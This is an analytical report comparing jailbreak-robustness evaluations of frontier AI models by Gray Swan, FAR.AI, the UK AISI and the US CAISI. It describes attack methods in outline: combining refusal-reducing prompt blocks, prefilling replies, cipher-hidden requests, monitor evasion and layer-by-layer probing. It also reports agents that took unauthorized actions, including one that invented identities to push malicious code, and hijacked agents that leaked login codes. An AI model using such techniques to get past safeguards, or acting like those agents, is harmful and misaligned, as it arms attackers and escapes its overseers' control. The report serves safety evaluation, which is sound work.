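The September cards allow a rough comparison between companies. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, on sets of almost the same size. If the sets were also similar in content, a gap that large probably reflects a real difference in resistance to these attacks. But Fable 5.1's result includes runs handled by another model. Anthropic reports that its classifiers passed 23% of the runs to Opus 4.8, and that attacks succeeded in five of 7,124 runs, one of them on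 Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also left out every model that participants had attacked in the competitions that supplied the benchmark. Attackers tailor their methods to the model they are attacking, so those models tend to score worse than newer ones that nobody has attacked yet. Leaving them out makes the comparison fairer but not completely fair, because models from one developer share weaknesses, and attacks written for one model may still work on its successor.

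Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, raises the same problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, includes results from Shade but urges caution in using them to compare models, because Gray Swan trained the attacker against Claude. Its attacks may therefore exploit Claude's weaknesses better than Beam's.

Finally, the competitions help developers improve the models that Gray Swan tests later. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) explains that companies receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models to train defenses, while Gray Swan holds some attacks back for future testing. Gray Swan plans new competitions every quarter. A company that takes part regularly will have more of these attacks to train on than one that doesn't, and its models may improve more on Gray Swan's benchmarks than against attackers who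 use other methods.

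## FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

In Gray Swan's competitions, participants chose which models to attack and how, so each model faced different attacks. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, instead prepared one set of attacks in advance and ran it on models from four developers in June and July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

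FAR.AI gave every model the same harmful requests and used the same judges to score the answers. Figures from system cards are rarely comparable in this way. FAR.AI tested the models through the developers' own APIs, with whatever safeguards the developers ran there.

### How the test works

The team collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from papers, public code and online forums. It adapted most of them, since developers tend to patch the exact wording of well-known attacks. The blocks consist of 23 that can carry a harmful request on their own, 21 additions that make a refusal less likely, 17 that change the form of the text, and 6 scripted follow-up messages. An attack combines one of the 23 with any number of additions, at most one change of form and an optional follow-up, which allows more than 100 million combinations.

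FAR.AI tested 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. All were static, and even the follow-ups used fixed wording.

The attacks had 360 goals, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the goals are requests for technical details that are harmful whatever the stated purpose. The other half are less technical requests with an openly stated harmful intent. FAR.AI generated most of the goals with a DeepSeek model it had jailbroken, and two outside experts reviewed each of the technical ones.

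Running every attack on every goal would have taken 540,000 conversations per model. FAR.AI instead applied a three-stage filter separately to each combination of attack, model and domain.

1. The attack had to work on at least 4 of 8 goals.
2. It then had to work on at least half of 24 new goals.
3. Finally, it had to work on at least 75% of all 72 goals in the domain.

FAR.AI calls an attack that passes all three stages a universal jailbreak. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, explained in an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, why it judges each domain separately. People who write ransomware mostly don't build bombs, so a jailbreak that works only for cyberattacks is still very useful to someone. The 75% threshold is harder to defend, because it excludes an attack that works on 70% of the cyber goals, which would still be useful to a criminal.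 Gleave thinks people may focus too much on universal jailbreaks, because a narrow one that reveals a key step could also do great harm.

### What FAR.AI found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found (estimated above $14,000) |
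| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found (estimated above $14,000) |

These totals count an attack once if it was universal in at least one domain. About 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently, because both sets of attacks did best on nearly the same combinations of model and domain (a rank correlation of 0.93). One person made all 500 choices without tailoring them to any particular model, so someone who tailored attacks to a model might find more.

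Chance can't explain the gap between the top two models and the others. If 1.8% of random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, as for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the chance of finding none in 1,000 attacks would be less than one in ten million. But the test can't rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, since both scored zero.

Timm and colleagues also tested some older models and found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. In biology, ten of the expert's attacks were universal for Grok 4.3 and none were for Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3, or worse, in the other four domains.

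Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology. Gleave says this is because developers started with biology, the focus of their voluntary commitments, and because dangerous questions are easier to separate from harmless ones there. In chemistry, much of the sensitive knowledge concerns manufacturing, which has many legitimate uses.

FAR.AI's results for plain requests fit this explanation. The team sent each request ten times without a jailbreak and recorded how often the API rejected it before the model wrote anything. The figures below are averages across the two halves of the goal set.

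| Requests blocked by the API | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 39% | 82% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 90% | 11% | 8% | 88% |

However, blocking plain requests does not guarantee protection against jailbreaks. Grok 4.5's API blocked 39% of the chemical requests and GPT-5.6 Sol's blocked only 1%, but FAR.AI found universal chemical jailbreaks for Grok and none for Sol. Sol's protection against chemical jailbreaks must have come from its refusal training or from safeguards that act later. Without a jailbreak, nearly all the requests that reached the models also failed. At least one of the ten tries succeeded for 15 of the 360 goals on Grok 4.5, for one goal each on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sol, and for none on Fable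 5.

The leaderboard includes no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would rank first. Fable 5's perfect row in the table is probably due in part to its wide safety margin. Gleave recalled asking it how sake is fermented and having the conversation passed to a weaker model because the question was about biology.

### Why finding nothing gives a bound and not a price

FAR.AI measures robustness mainly in dollars, which it calculates in two ways. The simpler one divides the money spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This gives the figures above of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which imply total spending of about $3,700 and $5,000 respectively.

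FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds that breaking Grok's cyber safeguards cost $24, apparently by the same calculation. It also wrongly claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain. An attack only had to be universal in one domain to count, and no attack on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology.

An actual attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. The other calculation, which Timm and colleagues give in an appendix, estimates the cost of this search roughly as

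price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate.

FAR.AI imagines an attacker who tries each candidate jailbreak on 8 goals, drops it if fewer than half of the tries work, and runs the survivors on 103 goals to confirm that they are universal. With 103 goals, the attacker has an 80% chance of recognizing a jailbreak whose true success rate is 85%, and at most a 5% chance of accepting one whose rate is 75%. The formula also gives near-duplicates less weight, because ten versions of one idea are harder to stumble on than ten unrelated weaknesses. A model with ten unrelated weaknesses therefore costs less to break. Outside biology, the estimated cost runs from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

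If a search finds no jailbreaks, the estimated success rate is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, even though some jailbreaks may exist. If 0.3% of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time (0.997^1000). Finding none in 1,000 is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate up to about 0.3%.

At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker would have to try about 333 candidates on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing one candidate gives a lower bound on the average cost. The true rate might be far lower, which would make the search much more expensive, or zero, in which case random search would never work.

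Timm and colleagues put the bound at $14,200 and interpret it as the least an attacker would have to spend, but a lucky attacker could spend less. Even if the average search took 333 candidates, about a quarter of attackers would succeed within the first 100.

The $14,200 figure is also doubtful. It is the same for every model and domain where FAR.AI found nothing, even though the formula includes the price per attempt, which differs between models. It also stays the same for an attacker who skips the quick test on 8 goals and runs every candidate on 103, which should make the search about 13 times as expensive when almost every candidate fails.

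Random search on Grok 4.5 took at least 40,000 attempts for roughly $3,700, or at most about nine cents per attempt. At that price, testing 333 candidates on 8 goals each would cost around $250. The bound for Grok 4.5 in biology should be a few hundred dollars, not $14,200. FAR.AI may have applied one common ceiling to all the empty cells, but the appendix doesn't explain this. The counts of universal jailbreaks are better evidence than the dollar bound, and they separate the two pairs of models.

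None of the costs include building the toolkit, so FAR.AI describes them as a measure of relative difficulty rather than a market price. They also leave out the risk that a developer notices thousands of harmful requests and closes the account. Gleave considers that risk small at present because resellers make it cheap to get another account.

### What the attacks could touch

Timm and colleagues describe the attacker's access in two ways that don't quite agree. In explaining how they queried the models, they write that they sent each attack as a single user message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups. But some of the building blocks they list act on the system prompt, and others add invented earlier turns to the conversation. Their list of places an attack can act on also includes tool definitions and tool results.

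The attacks probably used the system prompt and conversation history, because FAR.AI sampled at random from all 21 additions, and some are defined by their place in the system prompt or the history. If so, "a single user message" may mean only that one message carried the harmful request. Alternatively, FAR.AI may have put everything into that message. It is unclear whether any attack used tools.

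If many of the successful attacks depended on the system prompt or invented conversation turns, the results apply to API customers and may overstate what an app user could do. FAR.AI could resolve this by publishing how many attacks of each kind it ran.

FAR.AI sent chat requests to closed models. It did not fine-tune them, work with downloaded weights, or test them as agents carrying out tasks. Gleave said that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight model and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. FAR.AI left open-weight models off the first version of the leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them.

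Another FAR.AI test shows how much the access tier can matter. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests. When they started its reply with the same short text every time, the rate rose to as much as 99.4%. The leaderboard does not list the start of the reply among the things its attacks could change.

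FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because each one needs its own search against the live model, which would have been too expensive for 1,500 attacks and 360 goals. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can work especially well on the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break the best-defended models. Given that time, such an expert might still break a model that scores zero on the leaderboard.

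It is also consistent with occasional failures. Gliha and Freeman (2026) report in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that in November 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, bypassed the safeguards of four AI platforms and got plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. The four were apparently ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, because the keywords of IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) include those names. A finding like this needs only a few successful requests, while FAR.AI's final stage required at least 54 out of 72.

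### Settings that differed between models

FAR.AI ran the models at different reasoning levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 used a high level throughout. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a medium level in the first stage, and FAR.AI planned to raise it to high for any attack that got past that stage. Timm and colleagues point out that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. If so, Fable 5 and Sol came out ahead despite being tested at a disadvantage.

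The maximum answer length also differed, from 128,000 tokens (pieces of text, most shorter than a word) for Fable 5 and Sol to 30,000 for Grok 4.5 and 8,192 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A lower limit could cut off a harmful answer and make an attack look less successful. FAR.AI found that answers may have been cut off in fewer than 0.1% of cases, and for Gemini this would only have hidden jailbreaks. Neither difference gives reason to doubt the order of the two pairs.

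### How reliable the judges are

Three automated judges scored each answer. One rated how fully the model had complied, another whether the answer addressed the attacker's goal, and a third what share of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack counted as successful only if all three scores were high enough. All three judges ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, so they may share some mistakes.

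Members of FAR.AI's red team labeled 600 answers to check the judges, and their labels matched the judges' verdicts 89.0% of the time. The judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. Agreement was initially 86.0%, with 84 answers in dispute. Reviewers then relabeled only those 84, without seeing the earlier verdicts. The final figure is therefore slightly inflated, because relabeling only disputed answers could raise agreement but not lower it.

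False alarms can't explain the universal jailbreaks, since an attack that never worked would be expected to score around 2%, far below 75%. Missed jailbreaks matter more. If the judges miss 23.6% of successes regardless of the attack, an attack must actually work on about 98% of goals before its expected score reaches 75%, which makes FAR.AI's definition of universal much stricter in practice than the 75% threshold suggests.

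In biology, the judges missed 33% of the real jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology goal would score about 67% on average and usually fail the final stage. The absence of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore weaker evidence of strong safeguards than it appears. Still, some attacks can clear the threshold, as the ten on Grok 4.3 did, and the high share of blocked biology requests suggests that the safeguards have a large effect. The 33% figure is also uncertain because it comes from 60 answers. FAR.AI balanced most of its sample by the judges' own verdicts, so the miss rate for very successful attacks may be lower.

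Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't change the order of the models because the judges made them at similar rates on different models. The judges missed 24.7% of jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% on Grok 4.3. But the labeled sample contained no real jailbreaks of a Claude or GPT model, so nobody could measure the judges' miss rate on those models. The Claude and GPT models in the sample were also older ones, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

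Their other arguments are stronger. The gap in counts is very large, and the order stayed the same when they varied the threshold for a universal jailbreak between 60% and 90%. Even at 60%, no attack on Fable 5 or Sol counted as universal. At the average miss rate, an attack that really worked on about 80% of goals should have met that threshold.

The judges did not check whether the answers were correct, and jailbreaks can make a model less accurate. Gleave cited one experiment in which accuracy on mathematics questions fell by up to 92%, but also newer research by Anthropic that found almost no loss in recent models. FAR.AI had no helpful-only version of most of the models for comparison, so it can't tell how much of their ability remained after its jailbreaks. The loss would have to differ greatly between models to reverse a ranking based on results of 385 and zero.

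### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

Alongside the rankings, FAR.AI published the first version of a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, strong enough that no known or easily discovered attack of the kinds FAR.AI tested can reliably get harmful help in the five domains. A model that fails the standard is easy to jailbreak in ways that other companies already prevent. Timm and colleagues intend the standard as a floor, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks or to attacks in other harm areas.

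The standard specifies which attacks to resist and lets developers choose the defenses. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defense, such as monitors for the model's reasoning and activations, and separate filters for inputs and outputs. They also want developers to test combinations of attacks, because many safeguards that stop each technique alone fail when an attacker combines several. When asked to choose a single defense, Gleave picked monitoring the conversation while forcing the model to reason. He finds that it is rarely possible to stop a jailbroken model from mentioning its harmful plan in its reasoning.

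FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test more closely. The standard's word "reliably" is too vague for either use. If it means the leaderboard's 75% threshold, a model could pass even if many attacks worked on 60% of requests in every domain. A government would also need to limit how often models refuse harmless requests, or developers could pass by blocking too much.

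The standard treats all universal jailbreaks alike, but developers disagree about how much each one matters. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. This is a fair objection to ranking models by their number of jailbreaks, but Shah did not argue that the 231 found by the expert's attacks were harmless. Anthropic credited Fable 5's result to its sustained investment in safeguards. When Gleave reported flaws, one developer told FAR.AI that fixing a serious universal jailbreak was not on its roadmap, while another treated a similar one as its highest priority.

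### What has changed since July

All four models now have successors, and the July results may not apply to them. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its report before publication, so they have had months to defend against these attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* also says that FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release. As with Gray Swan's benchmarks, a developer that has fixed weaknesses found in such tests may do better on this leaderboard than against other attackers. FAR.AI plans to revise the attacks as well as add models, so a change in a developer's score between two versions of the standard could come from the new attacks or from a new model.

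Rankings by F5, a company that sells security software, suggest that positions can change quickly. F5 (2026) reported in August that Fable 5 had entered its security ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, much as in FAR.AI's test. In a version of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* with newer models, Grok 4.7 was third and Fable 5.1 seventh. This is a good reason not to judge Grok 4.7 by Grok 4.5's results, though it doesn't prove that Grok 4.7 would pass FAR.AI's test, because F5 uses different attacks and scoring.

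Google's newer model has probably not closed the gap with OpenAI's. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance of getting help with chemical weapons in a single attempt at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November. These per-attempt rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks.

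## The UK AI Security Institute's safeguard tests

FAR.AI measured robustness by the cost of an automated search, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures it by how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public overview of two years of research on more than 30 leading AI systems. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it attacked, but it doesn't say how many it tested this way.

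### What the hours measure

AISI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works across a range of malicious requests. The published times come from four comparisons.

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date (two leading systems, six months apart) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Provider (two recent models) | 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |
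| Harm area (one model, other harms against biological misuse) | 10 minutes | About 5 hours | About 30 |
| Access to weights (an open-weight model against a well-defended closed one) | 20 minutes | About 5 hours | About 15 |

The comparisons by release date and by provider both concern biological misuse. For the last three rows, AISI counted answers as successful only if they were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. For the row on release dates, it instead reports how often the model complied, and warns that this doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

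The best-known result is a 40-fold rise in the time an expert needed to break a system's safeguards, from ten minutes on an older system to seven hours on a newer one. On the older system, the expert found and applied a vulnerability that was already public, and it worked on 98% of requests. On the newer one, the expert had to develop a new and complex attack, which worked on 89%. The ten minutes therefore exclude the time other people spent discovering the public vulnerability. Without their work, the older system would have taken longer to break and the ratio would have been smaller. But the expert might also have needed more than seven hours to reach 98% on the newer system, which would have made the ratio larger.

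AISI doesn't say whether the two systems came from the same developer. Recent models from different providers differed about tenfold, so part of the 40-fold rise could reflect a more careful developer rather than six months of progress. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described the findings as "huge strides" in safeguards, but acknowledged that every tested system remained vulnerable. AISI is more cautious, noting that progress can look rapid or very slow depending on the systems and harm areas measured, and that biology is among the best defended areas.

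AISI also gives a single time for each system and no range across experts, so luck could explain some of the difference between systems. If two systems were equally robust and an expert was equally likely to succeed at any moment, one search would still take at least ten times as long as the other about 18% of the time, and at least 40 times as long about 5% of the time. Real searches are probably less random, since experts make steady progress and can tell when they are getting close. Even so, a tenfold difference between two providers would be much more convincing if several experts had attacked each model.

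Davies, who presented the same results in his talk, called attack time "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones. The metric is rough partly because the experts improve along with the defenses. If an hour of their work achieves more now than a year ago, the times understate how much stronger the safeguards have become.

### Why protection is so uneven

The gap between five hours and ten minutes on a single model is partly due to monitors that cover only one harm area. Coverage can also be uneven within an area. AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

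Differences between providers reflect both overall investment and which products each company chooses to protect with its strongest defenses. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if its monitor is less capable, because an attacker might converse with the model in a language or code that the monitor can't read. The weak correlation between capability and robustness that Davies reported comes from the 2025 agent challenge, not the later agent-hijacking competition.

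AISI doesn't explain whether its experts altered the open-weight model's weights or only wrote prompts. Either way, the 20 minutes for that model is close to the 30 minutes for the weaker provider, so an attacker may gain little from downloading a model if a poorly defended closed one is available.

AISI broke everything it tested, but it argues that even five or seven hours of resistance is useful because safeguards give defenders time. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, and sooner or later someone will release one without good protection. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay attackers' access to that ability, and defenders can use the delay to fix vulnerable software or prepare in other ways.

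According to *Updates on AISI's work*, the UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the trend continues and developers find no lasting way to protect open weights, an attacker who can't break a closed model could wait a few months for an open one with similar skills.

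### What anonymity hides

AISI names no model or company in its safeguard results and says it doesn't intend them to compare developers. Davies said his team had worked on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 with OpenAI, and on Constitutional Classifiers (an earlier version of Anthropic's input and output filters) with Anthropic. He didn't give a time for any of these systems.

Customers can't find out which provider's model lasted only 30 minutes. Researchers can't check the system card of the model that lasted seven hours to see whether its developer's own tests had predicted that result. A time of about five hours appears in three of the four comparisons, but it's unclear whether it belongs to one model or several. No one can check whether a developer has since fixed the weakness.

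Naming the weakest products would help attackers, and developers who give AISI access voluntarily might give less if they expected embarrassing headlines. AISI could reduce both problems by naming models after a delay, once developers had fixed or replaced them.

### How deep access shortens the search

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the access AISI had when it tested the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Several parts of that access could save an expert a lot of time.

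| What OpenAI provided | How it can help a tester |
|---|---|
| The reasoning of its safety monitors | Shows why a monitor flagged a message, so the next attempt can avoid the same mistake |
| Account bans switched off | Lets the tester trigger any number of flags without losing the account |
| Other safeguards switched off selectively | Lets the tester attack one layer at a time |
| Helpful-only models | Show what the model can do, so the tester can tell whether a jailbreak has made its answers worse |
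| Internal policy on biological misuse | Shows where OpenAI draws the line |
| Prototypes of unreleased safeguards | Let the tester start before launch |

OpenAI points out that real attackers can't see the monitors' reasoning and can be banned. It thinks some of AISI's attacks would be much harder for them to discover.

Testing one layer at a time could greatly reduce the number of tries needed to find a working attack. Suppose a system has two layers of safeguards and one trick in 100 gets past each. A tester who can switch off either layer needs about 100 tries per layer, or 200 in total, and then combines the two tricks. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked has to guess both tricks at once, which takes about 10,000 tries on average because only one pair in 10,000 works. The real difference is probably smaller, because a written refusal looks different from a classifier's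 block and gives the attacker some idea of which layer stopped them. Tricks can also interfere with each other, which would make the tester's job harder.

Five hours with deep access therefore isn't equivalent to five hours through an ordinary account. If one model lasted five hours against an expert with AISI's access, and another lasted as long against an equally good expert with a public account, the first would probably be more robust.

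Account bans make the difference larger. According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end of the collaboration. By then, universal attacks on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many flags during development. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. Bans matter less if attackers can cheaply buy new accounts, as Gleave thinks they can. It would be useful to report how many flags each successful attack set off, as well as the hours it took.

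The time recorded for an attack also leaves out what the testers learned beforehand. AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI fixed the problems and sent the system back for another round. Some of the flaws let users get malicious content into or out of the product without triggering moderation. After months of testing, an expert could start the next attack knowing far more about the system than an outsider would.

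OpenAI also mentions over 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards across three campaigns. That total can't be compared with AISI's times, because it includes all the hours worked, while AISI measured the time until someone first succeeded.

### Access to other developers' systems

Much less is public about AISI's access to other companies' models. In *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a summary from the law firm Burges Salmon, Whittaker says AISI and CAISI attacked several successive versions of Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found universal jailbreaks and ways to hide requests in ciphers, and Anthropic changed the design of the classifiers in response. Whittaker also says early access before release and live signals from the classifiers helped the testers. He doesn't say whether Anthropic provided helpful-only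 versions or suspended bans.

For the anonymous results, AISI describes its access only in general terms. It tests through an API, sometimes before release and sometimes with safeguards that differ from the public ones. It doesn't state which access its experts had for each recorded time. The 40-fold ratio understates the improvement in safeguards if the experts had deeper access to the newer system than to the older one, and overstates it if they had less.

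AISI can also have less access than an attacker. It often can't use developers' fine-tuning services, even though it warns that these services may create weaknesses that are hard to fix. If customers can fine-tune a model, a finding that testers needed a long time to jailbreak it through the API could make the product look safer than it is.

### Results for named models in 2026

OpenAI published the clearest result for a named model in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5. It reported that AISI's experts had developed a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns.

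OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check the final configuration because of a problem with the version it had received. The six-hour figure therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI later changed, and nobody outside the company had confirmed that the changes stopped the attack. OpenAI also reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside testers, but those seem to have been separate campaigns that didn't include AISI's attack.

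These six hours are hard to compare with the times in the *Trends Report* because AISI doesn't disclose which harms it tested or whose model it was. The report's seven hours, which would suggest that little had changed, were for biological misuse. Its ten minutes for other harms might be a better baseline and would suggest a large improvement.

According to Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. FAR.AI found none on GPT-5.6 Sol using static attacks, but AISI's experts could adapt their attacks to the target. OpenAI had used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks by the time it previewed GPT-5.6. If Penligent's account is right, even a search on that scale doesn't guarantee that a few skilled attackers will fail.

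Claude Fable 5 may be an exception to AISI's record of breaking every system it has tested, since Anthropic said in June that AISI had found no universal jailbreak for it. AISI might have found one with longer access.

Less public information is available for GPT-6 Astra. The jailbreak red-teaming section of OpenAI's system card covers the four private firms and SecureBio but gives no AISI result. AISI may not have tested Astra's misuse safeguards, or it may have shared its findings only with OpenAI and the government.

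The test of Astra that AISI published in September examined what the model does on its own initiative, not how hard it is for a user to misuse. In simulations, Astra attacked software supply chains without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Most of the 2026 posts that AISI lists under its red team also concern model behavior or the monitors that companies use to watch their own AI agents. In February, the institute published research on automating the search for universal jailbreaks, which makes expert hours a less complete measure of effort because computers do some of the work.

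One of AISI's October studies does test a safeguard, in open-weight models that work with proteins instead of text. AISI found that filtering the training data worked and was selective, but that further training might undo it. AISI had planned regular editions of its *Trends Report* but had not posted a second by late October 2026. The anonymous times from 2025 therefore remain its broadest published results on misuse safeguards, and they cover only models released up to October of that year.

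### Who decides what to publish

Before the *Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had shared its results mostly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Readers now get safeguard results mainly from AISI's combined results, which don't name models, and from developers' system cards, which include some results for named models. Developers decide what their cards include, so readers can't tell whether a missing result means that AISI ran no test or that the developer left it out. Neither AISI nor OpenAI explains in these publications whether a developer can stop AISI from naming a model.

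AISI names models more readily in capability evaluations than in safeguard tests. In 2026 it published cyber capability evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 under its own name, and one of Kimi K3 with CAISI. Part of the reason may be that capability results mostly help defenders know what to prepare for, while safeguard results can also help attackers choose which product to try.

Developers take part voluntarily. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported on August 6 that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had defended the voluntary system but had not ruled out a law. Narayan told Parliament on July 8 that AISI already received the recent core frontier models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. His list did not include other developers, such as xAI and Meta. Microsoft had agreed in May to work with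 AISI on safeguard testing.

The debate became more urgent later in July, when agents running on Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions during one of AISI's own cyber tests, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

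AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see the most the models could do, so the incident is poor evidence about the products that ordinary customers use. But it shows that deep access carries risks, and that a law requiring more of this testing would also have to require secure places to do it.

As of early August, the government had not committed to legislation. eWeek notes that any law would have to define whether a test covers only the model or also an agent with tools, credentials and network access. It would also have to specify which safeguards stay on during the test and how much the testers can see. A requirement to test before release wouldn't ensure that the public learns which models did badly unless Parliament also required AISI or the developers to publish the results by name.

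## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's model comparisons

CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, names models in its safeguard results, which AISI does not do. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. CAISI tests American models before release, mostly in private, and publishes assessments of Chinese models, using American models for comparison.

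### Private tests of American models

CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, and tests of those versions provide little evidence about how hard the finished product is to break.

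NIST doesn't say how many of these evaluations tested safeguards, and most of what the public knows about such tests comes from the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports no specific findings and refers readers to the companies' blog posts. OpenAI wrote that CAISI had attacked ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 to look for security flaws, and CyberScoop reported that the work had led to insights about two new vulnerabilities. Anthropic itself announced that US government testers had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.

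CAISI publishes much more about Chinese models. CNAS (2026), a national-security think tank, counted five reports on them by August 2026. The reports on DeepSeek's 2025 models and on GLM-5.2 include jailbreak and hijacking tests. The report on Kimi K2 Thinking covers only abilities, censorship and adoption, and CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro only for abilities and cost. The fifth report, on Kimi K3, mainly covers cyberattack skills.

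### The DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. All of these models are now old. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

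Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on US frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details. The 12-fold ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the rates for one task. R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests and the US models did so in 4%, a ratio of about nine.

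Ticong also writes that CAISI ran the models from local weights instead of using the vendors' APIs. This can only be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 aren't public. The evaluation therefore compared models CAISI could run itself with models it could only reach through a service.

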